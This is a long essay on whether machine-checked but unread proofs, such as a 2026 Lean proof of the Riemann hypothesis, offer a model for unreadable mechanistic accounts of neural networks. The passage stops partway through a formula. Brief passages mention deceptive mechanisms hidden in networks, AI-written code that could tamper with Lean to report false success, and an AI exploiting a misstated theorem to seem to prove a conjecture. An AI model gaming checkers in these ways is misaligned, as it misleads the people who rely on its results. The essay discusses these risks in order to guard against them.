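# Where the analogy between unsurveyable proofs and unreadable mechanistic accounts of neural networks breaks

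## Unreadable proofs, unreadable accounts of networks, and the argument from one to the other

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out how neural networks, the trained programs behind systems such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce their behaviour. Its most ambitious researchers want a complete account of a network's inner workings. For the largest networks, such an account might be too long for any person to read, which would seem to defeat the purpose. But mathematicians already accept some proofs that nobody has read, because a computer has checked every step. If a computer's check is enough for a proof, it might also be enough for an account of a network.

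### Proofs, and proofs too long to read

A proof is a chain of statements ending with the theorem, in which each statement is an accepted assumption or follows from earlier ones. Most proofs are surveyable, meaning that a competent person can read one through and check it as a whole. An unsurveyable proof is too long or too intricate for any person to check without a machine. The most famous is the proof of the four-colour theorem, that any flat map can be coloured with four colours so that no two regions with a common border match. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the theorem in 1976 by reducing the problem to a large number of cases and checking them with a computer.

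In *Looking for Busy Beavers*, De Mol (2012) studied a less famous example that gives a better sense of the scale. A Turing machine is a minimal imaginary computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to a table of rules. The Busy Beaver problem is to find the largest number of 1s that such a machine, started on a blank tape, can leave there before it halts. For machines with four states and two symbols, the answer is 13. One way of counting gives 6,975,757,441 of these machines. The mathematician Allen Brady ruled out most of them with general arguments, but about 550,000 remained, and each had to be checked for whether it halts and, if so, what it prints. A patient person could do some of these checks by hand, but there were too many to do them all that way.

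Running a computer through cases still leaves the question of whether the program did what its author intended. A formal proof removes much of that worry. Its author writes it in a logical language in which every step follows a stated rule. Here is a very small one. Let S(n) stand for "the number after n", so that 1 is S(0), 2 is S(1), and so on, and take two rules for addition:

a + 0 = a

a + S(b) = S(a + b)

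Then 2 + 2 = 2 + S(1) = S(2 + 1) = S(2 + S(0)) = S(S(2 + 0)) = S(S(2)) = S(3) = 4. Each step either replaces a number with its definition, or the reverse, or applies one of the two rules. Checking a step only requires comparing patterns of symbols, not understanding what a number is, so a program can do it. A proof of ten million steps just takes the program longer to check.

Such a program is a proof checker, and the small trusted part that accepts or rejects each step is its kernel. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) reports that Lean is the most popular language for this work among mathematicians. Every Lean proof has to pass the kernel, whether a person or a program wrote it. Kernels can have bugs. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes the usual precaution, which is to export the proof and run it through several separately written checkers, in the hope that they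 do not all share the same bug.

A kernel confirms that a proof establishes the statement as written, which may differ from the statement its author had in mind. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. Someone might write this in Lean as a claim about all natural numbers a, b and c. In Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the claim is false. Lean still compiles the statement, although no proof of it will ever pass. Somebody has to compare the formal statement with the intended one. In a formal proof, the statement of the theorem is the specification, a precise statement, fixed in advance, of what must be true for a claim to count as correct.

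### What a network is, and what an account of one looks like

A neural network is a long calculation with a great many adjustable numbers, called weights. The calculation runs in stages, called layers, and its intermediate results on a particular input are called activations. After training, the weights stay fixed, while the activations change with the input.

Take a network with two inputs, x and y. Its first layer computes max(0, x − y) and max(0, y − x), and its second layer adds the two results. On the inputs 5 and 3, the activations are 2 and 0, and the output is 2. Six weights (1, −1, −1, 1 in the first layer and 1, 1 in the second) determine everything the network does. A mechanistic account describes a network's internal parts and how they produce its behaviour. Here, one unit computes how far x exceeds y, and the other computes how far y exceeds x. At most one of them is above zero,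 so their sum is the distance between the two numbers. This account follows entirely from the weights, but it is what a person would count as knowing how the network works.

Language models are much larger, and most of them are transformers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe the design. For each position in the text the model keeps a list of numbers, the residual stream, and every layer adds to it:

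new stream = old stream + attention output + MLP output

The attention part consists of several heads, which carry information from one position in the text to another. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) part resembles the toy network above but is much larger, and it transforms the information at each position separately.

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes how developers design the training process, which then produces the network's mechanism. Engineers don't choose the weights themselves, and the result can be odd. One small transformer, trained to do addition on a clock face (where 9 + 5 makes 2), learned a method based on Fourier transforms. Roughly, it represents numbers as angles and adds them by combining rotations. Researchers worked this out only afterwards. Sharkey and colleagues divide such reverse engineering into breaking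 the network into parts, proposing what each part does, and testing the proposal.

The parts are usually called features. Barez and colleagues use the term for a structure in the activations that both predicts the presence of a concept and affects the behaviour connected with it. Suppose a direction in activation space has a high value whenever the model reads the word "blue" and a value near zero otherwise, and that raising the value shifts the model's output towards blue things. That direction is a feature for blue. Single units in a network seldom match one concept this neatly, and many respond to several unrelated concepts. A common hypothesis is that this happens because networks represent more features than they have dimensions.

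A circuit is a subset of a network's parts and connections said to carry out one task. In the standard example, the induction circuit, two attention heads work in sequence. Suppose a text mentions Ada Lovelace and repeats "Ada" a page later. The first head has recorded, at each word, which word came before it. The second head uses these records to find the word that followed "Ada" earlier, and raises the probability that "Lovelace" comes next. Another well-studied circuit completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) lists its sub-steps as detecting the repeated name, suppressing it, and copying the other name to the output. Researchers test proposals like these by ablation, which means removing or overwriting part of the computation to see what changes.

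Because features overlap so heavily, researchers often train a second, more readable network, called a replacement network, to stand in for part of the original. One kind, the sparse autoencoder, rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few items from a long list of candidate features. It might turn several thousand numbers into "3 parts French, 1 part legal language", plus a remainder the list doesn't capture. Another kind, the transcoder, replaces an MLP block. It takes the same input and is trained to produce the same output, but only a few of its units are active at a time. After replacing every MLP block this way, researchers can trace which features influence which others as the network produces a given word.

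### Why a complete account might be too long to read

The examples so far all fit in a paragraph. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) reports that research had dissected only toy models and small fragments of larger networks. According to Barez and colleagues, those who want fuller accounts argue that a partial one cannot rule out a hidden failure or a deceptive mechanism in the part it leaves out. The account would therefore have to be complete, which would take a lot of work for a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time.

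Sparse autoencoders have already recovered millions of features from single models. Suppose an account described ten million features in one twenty-word sentence each. Someone reading 250 words a minute, eight hours a day with no days off, would need about four and a half years to finish it. If each feature also had a hundred connections, each described in a sentence of the same length, reading about those would take some 450 years more. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* classes today's models with complex systems, whose behaviour comes from countless weak connections among huge numbers of components. If that is right, an account shortened by leaving out the weak connections may lose the behaviour it is meant to explain.

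Even a short account could be unreadable if it relied on concepts that have no natural human description. Barez and colleagues allow that a network may use such concepts consistently.

The account at the far end of the scale is what the slides *guarantees driven mechanistic interpretability* call the brute-force explanation, which traces the model's whole computation on every relevant input. It is perfectly faithful but useless for many purposes, and nobody could produce it for a language model. With a vocabulary of 100,000 word-pieces, there are 10¹⁰⁰ different prompts twenty pieces long. A mechanistic account has to compress the brute-force explanation, and how far it can do so is an open question.

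No human team is likely to write millions of entries by hand, and two of the best-known interpretability teams have turned to other work. Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it was moving away from ambitious reverse engineering. Anthropic's team had long made full understanding of network mechanisms its main goal, but Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that over the past year its priorities shifted substantially towards research that could benefit safety sooner.

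A complete account of a network remains conceivable because AI systems can write it. Barez and colleagues describe a pipeline that already exists for single features. One model reads passages on which a feature is strongly active and proposes a description, such as that it responds to Python code for reading and writing files. A second model uses only the description to predict where the feature will be active in new text, and the description's score is the correlation between these predictions and the feature's actual activity. Newer systems do similar work on circuits. In mathematics, AI systems already produce more than people can read. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million generated lines, according to Xena. Barez and colleagues expect the same difficulty in interpretability, where a comprehensive automated analysis may be hard for people to inspect or verify.

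### The argument by analogy

Set out step by step, the argument that this need not be a problem runs as follows.

1. People rightly rely on some proofs that nobody has read.
2. What makes this right is that a machine has checked every step.
3. A machine could check a mechanistic account of a network in the same way.
4. So the fact that nobody can read the account need not count against relying on it.

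The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge released in November 2026 is now an example for premise 1. It is 17 million lines of Lean and, as Maier (2026) points out in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, has no accompanying paper. The people who maintain Lean and its library still certified it a day after its release, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026). Premise 2 is about what justifies confidence in such a proof. If nobody has read it, something other than reading must justify that confidence, and the mechanical check is the obvious candidate.

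The argument depends mostly on premise 3, which has some support. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* discusses a project in which researchers trained a small transformer and then wrote several formal proofs of lower bounds on its accuracy. The longest proof checked every possible input and gave the tightest bound, while the shortest guaranteed almost nothing. So some claims about at least one network can be formally proved. Slides from the Topos Institute (2024) come close to making the whole argument. The team there asks whether anyone could build a trustworthy automated pipeline for discovering mechanistic explanations if human-level AI arrived tomorrow, and proposes formal proof as the highest standard such explanations could meet.

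The conclusion is only that being unreadable is not by itself an objection to an account, which leaves open whether any particular account is correct. Even so, networks differ from theorems in three ways that could make the argument fail.

The first difference is that an account of a network has no fixed specification. A formal proof comes with a statement that people can read and agree on before anyone opens the proof. No comparable statement specifies what a mechanistic account has to get right, and *Unboxing the Black Box* counts the lack of accepted measures of faithfulness, completeness or usefulness among the field's main problems. Safety claims are no easier to specify, and *the endgame for mechanistic interpretability* treats a formal definition of "harmful" as still missing. This difference counts against premise 3, because a machine needs something to check the account against.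 It also bears on premise 2, since mechanical checking may justify reliance only when people have read the statement.

The second difference is that a step in a formal proof either follows the rule or doesn't, while faithfulness comes in degrees. Faithfulness is how closely an account, a circuit or a replacement network matches what the original network computes. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) defines an explanation as faithful to the extent that its intermediate values closely match the model's over some range of inputs. The part of a network's activations that a sparse autoencoder fails to reconstruct is a mismatch of this sort. This difference challenges the phrase "in the same way" in premise 3. Someone has to decide how large a mismatch is acceptable, even though a machine can measure it.

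Finally, many claims about a network are empirical claims about a trained artifact, whose weights are whatever one training run happened to produce. Ayonrinde and Jaburi find it peculiar that researchers know every weight and can compute the output for any input, yet study the network much as naturalists study an animal, by observing, conjecturing and testing. Researchers also want to establish some claims that depend on more than the weights, such as that a certain feature stands for deception, or that a model will treat next year's users as it treated the test cases. This is an objection to premise 3 where a machine cannot check such claims by calculation. It is also an objection to the step to the conclusion, because a reader could accept that a machine had checked every calculation in an account and still doubt that the account holds for the model in use.

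## How mathematicians accept a proof that nobody has read

According to premise 2 of the argument, it is right to rely on an unread proof because a machine has checked every step. The Riemann hypothesis is a good test of this, because the people who accepted the proof published their reasons within a day. They ran three other checks before checking every step.

The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function. For a number s greater than 1, zeta is the sum

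ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

Mathematicians extend ζ from there to the complex numbers, which have a real part and an imaginary part. A zero is a value of s for which ζ(s) = 0. The numbers −2, −4, −6 and so on are called the trivial zeros, and the hypothesis is that every other zero has real part 1/2. If that is true, the count of primes up to a given size stays about as close to its expected value as possible. According to Maier, thousands of published results assume the hypothesis.

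Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, found the proof with Claude. He published a four-page note and an archive of 175,187 files, which contain about 819,000 theorems and lemmas and no comments for human readers. He also drafted a prose version with Claude, but it was more than 250,000 pages long and he chose not to publish it. He wrote that he had not yet mastered large parts of the argument. One person would need about eight years to read the 17 million lines of Lean at one line every five seconds, eight hours a day.

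The Lean and Mathlib communities followed a procedure that the Xena blog had described eight days before the release. Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, contains nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions from more than 700 contributors, according to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026).

### The statement is the right one

Alpöge's main theorem uses Mathlib's existing definition of the Riemann hypothesis. It is one sentence of Lean:

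| Lean | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `∀ (s : ℂ)` | For every complex number s, |
| `riemannZeta s = 0` | if ζ(s) = 0, |
| `¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)` | and s is not −2, −4, −6 or any further negative even number, |
| `s ≠ 1` | and s is not 1, |
| `s.re = 1 / 2` | then the real part of s is 1/2. |

Without the third line the statement would be false, since −2 is a zero and its real part is −2. The fourth line concerns s = 1, where zeta has no value because the sum grows without limit. But every function in Lean has a value everywhere, so Mathlib's zeta has one at 1. That value is a by-product of the construction, which includes the term 1/(1 − s), and Lean sets 1/0 to 0.

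Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, recount that Loeffler's first version of the formal statement left out the condition s ≠ 1, and that Kevin Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg pointed out the problem. If the value the formal definition happens to give at s = 1 had been 0, then 1 would have counted as a zero with real part 1, making the statement false for a reason unconnected with primes. The value is about −0.977, so the omission did no harm. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* includes a Lean proof that the versions with and without the condition are equivalent.

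As with the misstated version of Fermat's Last Theorem, only someone who knew what the hypothesis was meant to be could see the danger.

The terms in the statement, such as `riemannZeta`, have their own definitions, which rest on further definitions. Here the communities could rely on Mathlib, where experts in Lean and in number theory had already vetted the statement. Maier reports that people read the definitions by hand again after the release. For some other theorems, a reader has to check thousands of lines of definitions.

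### The code compiles

A Lean file is a program. Its author seldom writes out every logical step, and mostly uses commands, called tactics, that calculate the steps or search for them. Compiling the file runs the tactics, assembles their results into a full proof, and reports an error wherever a tactic fails.

Compiling a proof of this size takes a large machine. When Anthropic asked Buzzard, who writes the Xena blog, to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer quickly ran out of memory. He would not make any claim about the proof until he had seen it compile, and Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

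The fullest public record for the Riemann proof is *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, reports that all 175,187 modules (files of Lean code) had compiled without errors by 16:43 UTC on the day of the release. By the next day, dozens of people had compiled the library and obtained the same exported proof. Sutherland also compared the 8,322 Mathlib files in use with the official copies, byte for byte, because an altered Mathlib could have changed the meaning of zeta without changing the visible statement.

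Successful compilation is weak evidence on its own. Lean has a placeholder, `sorry`, that stands in for a missing proof, and a file that contains it still compiles, with a warning. An author can also declare a new axiom, which Lean accepts without proof, and in principle could simply assume the theorem. But Lean can list every axiom that a theorem depends on, however deeply buried, and a `sorry` shows up in that list as well. Alpöge's library has five headline theorems: the Riemann hypothesis, the same statement in the library's own wording, and three about related functions. Together they depend on three axioms, all of them standard in Lean:

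- `propext`: two statements that each imply the other count as equal.
- `Quot.sound`: related objects can be merged into one, as when 1/2 and 2/4 count as the same fraction.
- `Classical.choice`: from any collection known to have a member, it is possible to pick one.

### The code proves that statement

The last file of the library contains a theorem called `riemannHypothesis`, but the name doesn't guarantee what the theorem states. The author might have redefined a word or changed notation in another file, so that the final line looks like Mathlib's statement but means something else. Nobody was going to rule this out by reading 175,187 files.

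The communities avoided the problem by writing the statement again in a separate short file that imports only Mathlib. Sutherland's version of this file, which he calls the challenge, has all five statements, with `sorry` in place of each proof. Two separately written programs, Comparator and a mode of the proof checker con-leche, looked up each challenge theorem in Alpöge's library and confirmed that the two statements match, including the definitions they depend on. A person who has read the short file therefore knows what the long library proves.

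An error in the comparison program could therefore do as much damage as an error in the kernel. Rute (2025) made this point on the Lean community's forum, in a discussion of what such a tool should guarantee. Rute would allow the tool to be conservative and reject some good proofs. But if it ever approved a theorem with a mismatched statement or an extra axiom, Rute argued, Lean's developers should fix the error as quickly as they would a kernel bug.

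### The raw proof passes independent checkers

The last check covers the proof's steps. Lean can export a compiled library as a list of declarations in the kernel's language. Each declaration is a definition, an axiom, or a theorem with its full proof. A checker goes through the list in order. For each theorem, it uses the rules to compute what the proof establishes and compares the result with the theorem's statement. If the two agree, later entries can use the theorem. If any theorem fails, the whole proof is rejected. The export of Alpöge's library takes up 61.6 gigabytes and has about 1.5 million declarations.

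The export also solves a security problem. Compiling a library means running its author's code, and code from an untrusted author, human or AI, could delete files or tamper with Lean so that it falsely reports success. For this reason, Buzzard compiled the Fermat proof in a sandbox, a sealed-off part of the machine. An export contains only data and no code to run, so a person can check it on a machine where the author's code has never been. If the file contains a valid proof of the challenge statements, the theorems are proved, even if something went wrong while Lean was producing the export.

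These are the results that Sutherland had recorded by 22:05 UTC on the day of the release.

| Checker | What it checked | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Lean's own kernel | all 175,187 modules, one by one | accepted, finished about 18:17 UTC |
| nanoda | the full export | accepted in 27 min 42 s on 80 threads |
| con-leche | the full export | accepted in 3 min 15 s on 64 threads |
| lean4lean | all 175,187 modules, one by one | accepted, finished about 21:55 UTC |

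Five modules at first exceeded lean4lean's default step limit, but passed once Sutherland raised it. The copies of con-leche and its sister program con-ron that came with the newest Lean neither accepted nor rejected the proof, because it uses a kind of definition that they did not support. A more recent con-leche handled it. Lean's own kernel can use only one thread, which makes it very slow on the full export. The joint statement of 21 November lists this kernel among the checkers that had accepted the full export, but Maier describes that run as still unfinished on the morning of the 22nd. The discrepancy matters little, because the same kernel had already accepted every module separately.

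Running several checkers is the usual precaution against kernel bugs. Carneiro found and fixed one while working on lean4lean, and according to slides from Lean (2026), a disagreement between two kernels can reveal a bug that neither would catch alone. Breitner counts 36 checkers in the Lean Kernel Arena, a public collection. Since October, Lean has had a single command that exports a proof and reruns it through all the bundled kernels, as de Moura (2026) announced in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*. Two of these kernels, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs of their soundness.

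Anyone with about 100 gigabytes of memory and 70 gigabytes of disk space can repeat the main checks from the files Sutherland published, without compiling anything. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes a repetition that started earlier, from Alpöge's original archive, on servers at the University of Waterloo. It finished without errors on 21 November. Four days later, Luke Sernau, with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, released a rewritten proof of the same five theorems in about 76,000 lines. Rubinstein ran the checks on that version in five hours, and all six kernels, including Lean's own, accepted it.

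### What people still had to read

According to the instructions that come with the shorter version, a reader should look at the file of statements, the five theorems as they appear in the main file, and the list of axioms before trusting the result. Artificial Wasteland counts 24 lines in all, including Mathlib's definition of the hypothesis. The original library has about 700,000 lines that nobody needs to read for each of those 24.

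The 24 lines still need careful checking. Three of the five theorems are about Dirichlet L-functions, which are related to zeta and carry information about the primes in evenly spaced sequences such as 7, 17, 27, 37. The statements of these three came with the release, not from Mathlib, so people had not spent years reading them. One of them is that every zero with real part greater than 0 and less than 1 has real part exactly 1/2. If the author had typed `≤` instead of `<` in Lean, changing "greater than 0" to "at least 0", the theorem would have been false, because some of these functions have infinitely many zeros with real part 0.

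The 24 lines also omit the Mathlib definitions that give them their meaning. The shorter proof uses a later version of Mathlib than the original. Sutherland compared the two versions and found the same top-level definitions but some changes at lower levels. He noted that he had not formally checked that the versions are equivalent. A reader of the 24 lines therefore relies on Mathlib's reviewers as well.

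None of this gives anyone an understanding of why the hypothesis is true. De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof has to provide that understanding.

### The four-colour theorem

When Appel and Haken announced their proof of the four-colour theorem in 1976, no such procedure existed. *The Four Color Theorem* (Lipton, 2009) explains how the proof works. If some maps needed five colours, one of them would be the smallest. Appel and Haken listed roughly two thousand small patterns of regions. They showed that every map contains at least one of these patterns, and that a smallest map needing five colours cannot contain any of them, so no map needs five colours.

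People did the first part by hand, with a method called discharging. Each region starts with a charge of 6 minus the number of its neighbours, so a region with five neighbours gets 1 and a region with seven gets −1. If exactly three regions meet at every corner, which is the case that matters, Euler's formula implies that the total charge is 12. (A cube has six faces with four neighbours each, and 6 × 2 = 12.) Charge then moves between nearby regions according to fixed rules, which leave the total unchanged. Under these rules, a map with none of the listed patterns would end up with no positively charged regions. That is impossible if the total is 12, so the map must contain at least one of the patterns.

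The second part needed the computer. Removing a pattern from the smallest map that needs five colours leaves a map small enough to colour with four. The task is to show that this colouring can always be adjusted and extended to cover the gap, which means checking every colouring of the ring of regions around the pattern. A ring of 14 regions has 4,782,972 colourings, or about 199,000 if swapping the names of the colours makes no difference. The calculations took more than 1,200 hours of computer time.

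Paulson's *When is a computer proof a proof?* (2023) puts the number of patterns at 1,936, while *A 50-year-old computer-assisted proof* gives 1,834. Paulson recalls that people worried about errors in the program. Nobody seemed concerned about errors in the part done by hand, although it involved some ten thousand further cases and Appel's 13-year-old daughter did much of the work.

According to Lipton, some details in the proof turned out to be wrong, and Appel and Haken had to fix them. Haken, a former Siemens engineer, was not much troubled by the possibility of such errors. He told Lipton that if one of the patterns failed, he could easily find another to replace it. The proof's overall plan could therefore survive a local mistake.

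In 1997 Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas published a simpler proof on the same plan, with fewer than half as many patterns. Some people regard it as the first complete proof. Accepting it still required trusting a program. Georges Gonthier removed that requirement in 2005 with a formal proof in Coq, a proof assistant similar to Lean. Coq's kernel checked the whole proof, including the part showing that the procedure for testing patterns is correct.

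### Kepler's conjecture

Kepler conjectured that equal spheres cannot be packed more densely than in the pyramid greengrocers use to stack oranges, which fills about 74 per cent of the space. Thomas Hales proved this in 1998 with the help of very large computer calculations. After years of work, the journal's referees reported that they were 99 per cent certain the proof was correct but could not vouch for all the calculations. At a Royal Society meeting in 2004, the mathematician Robert MacPherson said that the theoretical part had been refereed in the normal way, but that no human had managed to check the computer part. He asked whether the conjecture should count as proved, and those present could not agree.

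The referees were ninety-nine per cent certain that the proof was correct, which is an odd verdict for a proof. They had found no doubtful step, but they had run out of ways to check the steps that remained.

Hales settled the matter by leading a project to write a formal proof, in which a kernel could check the theory and the calculations by the same rules. By his figures, the project took about 20 work-years and the proof came to about 500,000 lines. AI systems produced the Fermat proof of 2026, which has 13 million lines, in 11 days.

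Formal proofs have become easier to produce, which has changed what they are used for. The four-colour theorem and Kepler's conjecture each already had an ordinary proof that mathematicians understood in outline and mostly believed, and the formal version removed the remaining doubt. The Riemann proof came without an ordinary version, so confidence in it had to come from the four checks.

### A certificate of 200 terabytes

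The numbers 3, 4 and 5 form a Pythagorean triple, because 3² + 4² = 5². The Boolean Pythagorean triples problem is whether it is possible to colour every positive whole number red or blue so that no such triple is all one colour. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek showed that this is possible for the numbers up to 7,824 but not up to 7,825.

The positive half is easy to confirm, since a program only has to check each triple in their colouring. The negative half is much harder, because there are 2⁷⁸²⁵ ways to colour the numbers up to 7,825. That number has 2,356 digits, which is far too many colourings to try.

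Heule and colleagues used a SAT solver, a program that determines whether a set of yes-or-no conditions can all hold at once. Each triple contributes two conditions. For 3, 4 and 5, they are "at least one of these is red" and "at least one of these is blue". If the conditions cannot all hold, the solver can write out a certificate, a record that lets a checker confirm a claim without repeating the search that found it. This certificate is a long list of further conditions that ends in a contradiction, and a fixed rule justifies each condition from the ones before it. For example, "3 is red or 5 is red" and "3 is blue or 5 is red" together imply that 5 is red.

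Paulson puts the proof at 200 terabytes, more than 3,000 times the size of the Riemann export, and in 2023 called it the largest ever. A person could inspect only small samples of it. The solver can guess, backtrack and follow rules of thumb that nobody has justified, because only the list needs checking and a bad guess just wastes time.

Paulson's other example is a result that initially had no certificate. A projective plane of order 10 would be an arrangement of 111 points and 111 lines, with 11 points on each line and exactly one line through any two points. In 1989 a huge computer search established that no such plane exists. The evidence was the program's report that its exhaustive search had found nothing, so a sceptic could only study the program or run another search. More recently, a SAT solver confirmed the result and produced a very large proof in logic.

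### The features that do the work

Premise 2 is therefore too narrow. A machine's check of every step is essential, but it would be worth much less without the arrangements around it. Five features make a proof that nobody has read acceptable to mathematicians.

1. A short statement. Even a perfect checker would be no help to someone who did not know what theorem it had confirmed.

2. Exact rules. Each step either follows a rule or does not, so confidence does not drain away as a proof gets longer. Suppose instead that each of the 1.5 million declarations in the Riemann export had an independent one-in-100,000 chance of being wrong. The chance that all of them were right would be about three in ten million.

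3. A small checker. A kernel is small enough for people to study, for rivals to rewrite from scratch and, in the case of con-leche, for someone to supply with a proof of its own soundness.

4. Separation of finding from checking. The checkers took no account of Alpöge's reputation, or of how Claude had come up with the argument, or of the fact that neither Alpöge nor anyone else could explain it from end to end. This is also what makes it safe to accept a proof from a source that nobody trusts.

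5. Independent repetition. Sutherland, Rubinstein and others ran the checks on different machines, with checkers that had different authors. To mislead all of them, an error would have had to survive every one of those changes. Repetition also helps with the part that no kernel can check, since it was a second and a third reader who noticed the trouble at s = 1.

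## What is being claimed: a theorem's statement against an account with no fixed specification

According to premise 3, a machine could check a mechanistic account of a network the same way it checks a proof. A proof checker needs a statement to check the proof against, and people need to have read that statement. For the Riemann hypothesis, they had to read 24 lines. It is much less clear what they would read for a network.

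### Formal statements that miss their target

Mathlib's file, which Sutherland reproduces, names the Lean sentence for the Riemann hypothesis with the words `def RiemannHypothesis : Prop`. `def` introduces a definition and `Prop` is Lean's word for a statement, so the code specifies what a proof would have to establish without asserting that the hypothesis is true. Mathlib had a formal statement of the hypothesis by March 2025, twenty months before Alpöge released his proof, so nobody could have shaped that statement to fit the proof.

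The definition is correct only if `riemannZeta` is, but mathematicians have strong tests for that too. Zeta is the only function that equals its original sum wherever the sum converges and is complex differentiable everywhere except at 1. So if two people define it correctly in different ways, they can prove that they have defined the same function. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* also lists long-known facts about zeta that are proved in Mathlib, such as ζ(2) = π²/6, which would be false for most wrong definitions.

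Other formal statements have had far less scrutiny. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by an AI model, about 290 of them with Lean code. Kevin Buzzard reports on Xena that for about 38 of these, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper's main theorem is Lech's conjecture, a question in commutative algebra that had been open since 1960. The headline theorem in its Lean code is instead the paper's Corollary 5.4, which Buzzard calls an impressive achievement. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, and Buzzard's impression is that it published some of the code before it was finished. Still, anyone who took "checked in Lean" to mean that a paper's main theorem had been checked would be wrong about roughly one in eight of the papers with Lean code.

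AI systems often make mistakes when they translate a theorem into Lean. In *Turing Agent*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a system built for this task on 143 problems from theoretical computer science. Nearly all of its formal statements compiled, but only about 57 to 62 per cent kept the meaning of the original, and the other systems tested did worse. Loeffler and Stoll warn that an AI searching for a proof could exploit such a mistake. Mathematicians might then believe that it had settled a conjecture when it had only proved a similar and much easier statement.

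Sometimes even the statement is too long to check comfortably. The company Axiom has announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. According to Buzzard, its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and he has yet to meet anyone who claims to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases in the list. He considers the proof itself by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right, presumably because a mistake in the definitions would probably have made the list wrong, and a false statement can't be proved. However, the proof would not reveal a mistake that made the theorem easier to prove.

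These problems are real but manageable. Buzzard could find the 38 mismatches because each paper states its theorem in ordinary mathematical language, which he could compare with the code. Nobody has written an equivalent statement for a mechanistic account.

### Two ways to compute XOR

The easiest thing to specify is how well a network performs its task. Let M be the network, let y(x) be the correct answer for input x, and suppose that inputs arrive with known probabilities. The claim is then

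P[M(x) = y(x)] ≥ b

or in words, the network is right with probability at least b. Once someone has written down the inputs, their probabilities and the correct answers, this is as definite as any theorem, and researchers have proved such bounds for small networks. But it only concerns the network's outputs.

The function XOR ("exclusive or") shows how much that leaves out. It takes two inputs, x and y, each 0 or 1, and gives 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Method A computes it by checking that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Method B computes it by checking whether x is 1 and y is 0, or y is 1 and x is 0.

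| x | y | x or y | x and y | Method A | x without y | y without x | Method B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | **0** | 0 | 0 | **0** |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | **1** | 0 | 1 | **1** |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | **1** | 1 | 0 | **1** |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | **0** | 0 | 0 | **0** |

The small network described earlier, with units max(0, x − y) and max(0, y − x), uses method B. On these inputs, its first unit is 1 only when x is 1 and y is 0, its second is 1 only when y is 1 and x is 0, and the output is their sum. Another network could have the units max(0, x + y) and max(0, x + y − 1), and output the first minus twice the second. Its first unit is above zero when at least one input is 1, and its second is above zero only when both are, so this network uses method A. Both networks give the right output on all four inputs, so "M computes XOR without error" is true of both, and proving it does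 not establish which method a network uses.

### A replacement that matches

Another candidate compares part of the network with a more readable replacement. Let f be one layer of the network, r its replacement, and h(x) the activations that enter the layer on input x. The claim is

‖r(h(x)) − f(h(x))‖ ≤ ε for every x in X

where the double bars stand for the distance between two lists of numbers. Someone has to choose the set of inputs X, the way of measuring distance and the tolerance ε. After that, the claim is definite.

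Even when ε is 0, the formula establishes little about mechanism. The layer f is a perfect replacement for itself but explains nothing. Several readable replacements can also match f exactly while using different steps. For example, a network can compute the distance between two numbers x and y by adding the outputs of two units, max(0, x − y) and max(0, y − x). A replacement that finds the larger number and subtracts the smaller one would give the same result by different steps. The formula constrains only the layer's inputs and outputs, so any claim about the steps in between needs a further condition.

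### Swapping internal states

Causal abstraction adds such a condition. If a network really uses an algorithm, then interfering with one of its intermediate steps should have the effect the algorithm predicts.

The two methods for XOR make different predictions for the input (0, 0) when the result of the first step is replaced with that step's result on (1, 1). In method A, the first step, "x or y", changes from 0 to 1 while "x and y" stays at 0, so the answer changes to 1. In method B, the first step, "x without y", is 0 on both inputs, so the answer stays at 0.

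The same swap works on the networks, and each network does what its own method predicts. In the network with units max(0, x − y) and max(0, y − x), the first unit is 0 on both inputs, so overwriting it changes nothing. In the other network, overwriting the first unit changes it from 0 to 2. The output also changes from 0 to 2, which counts as a 1 if any output above 1/2 does.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give the general condition:

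τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

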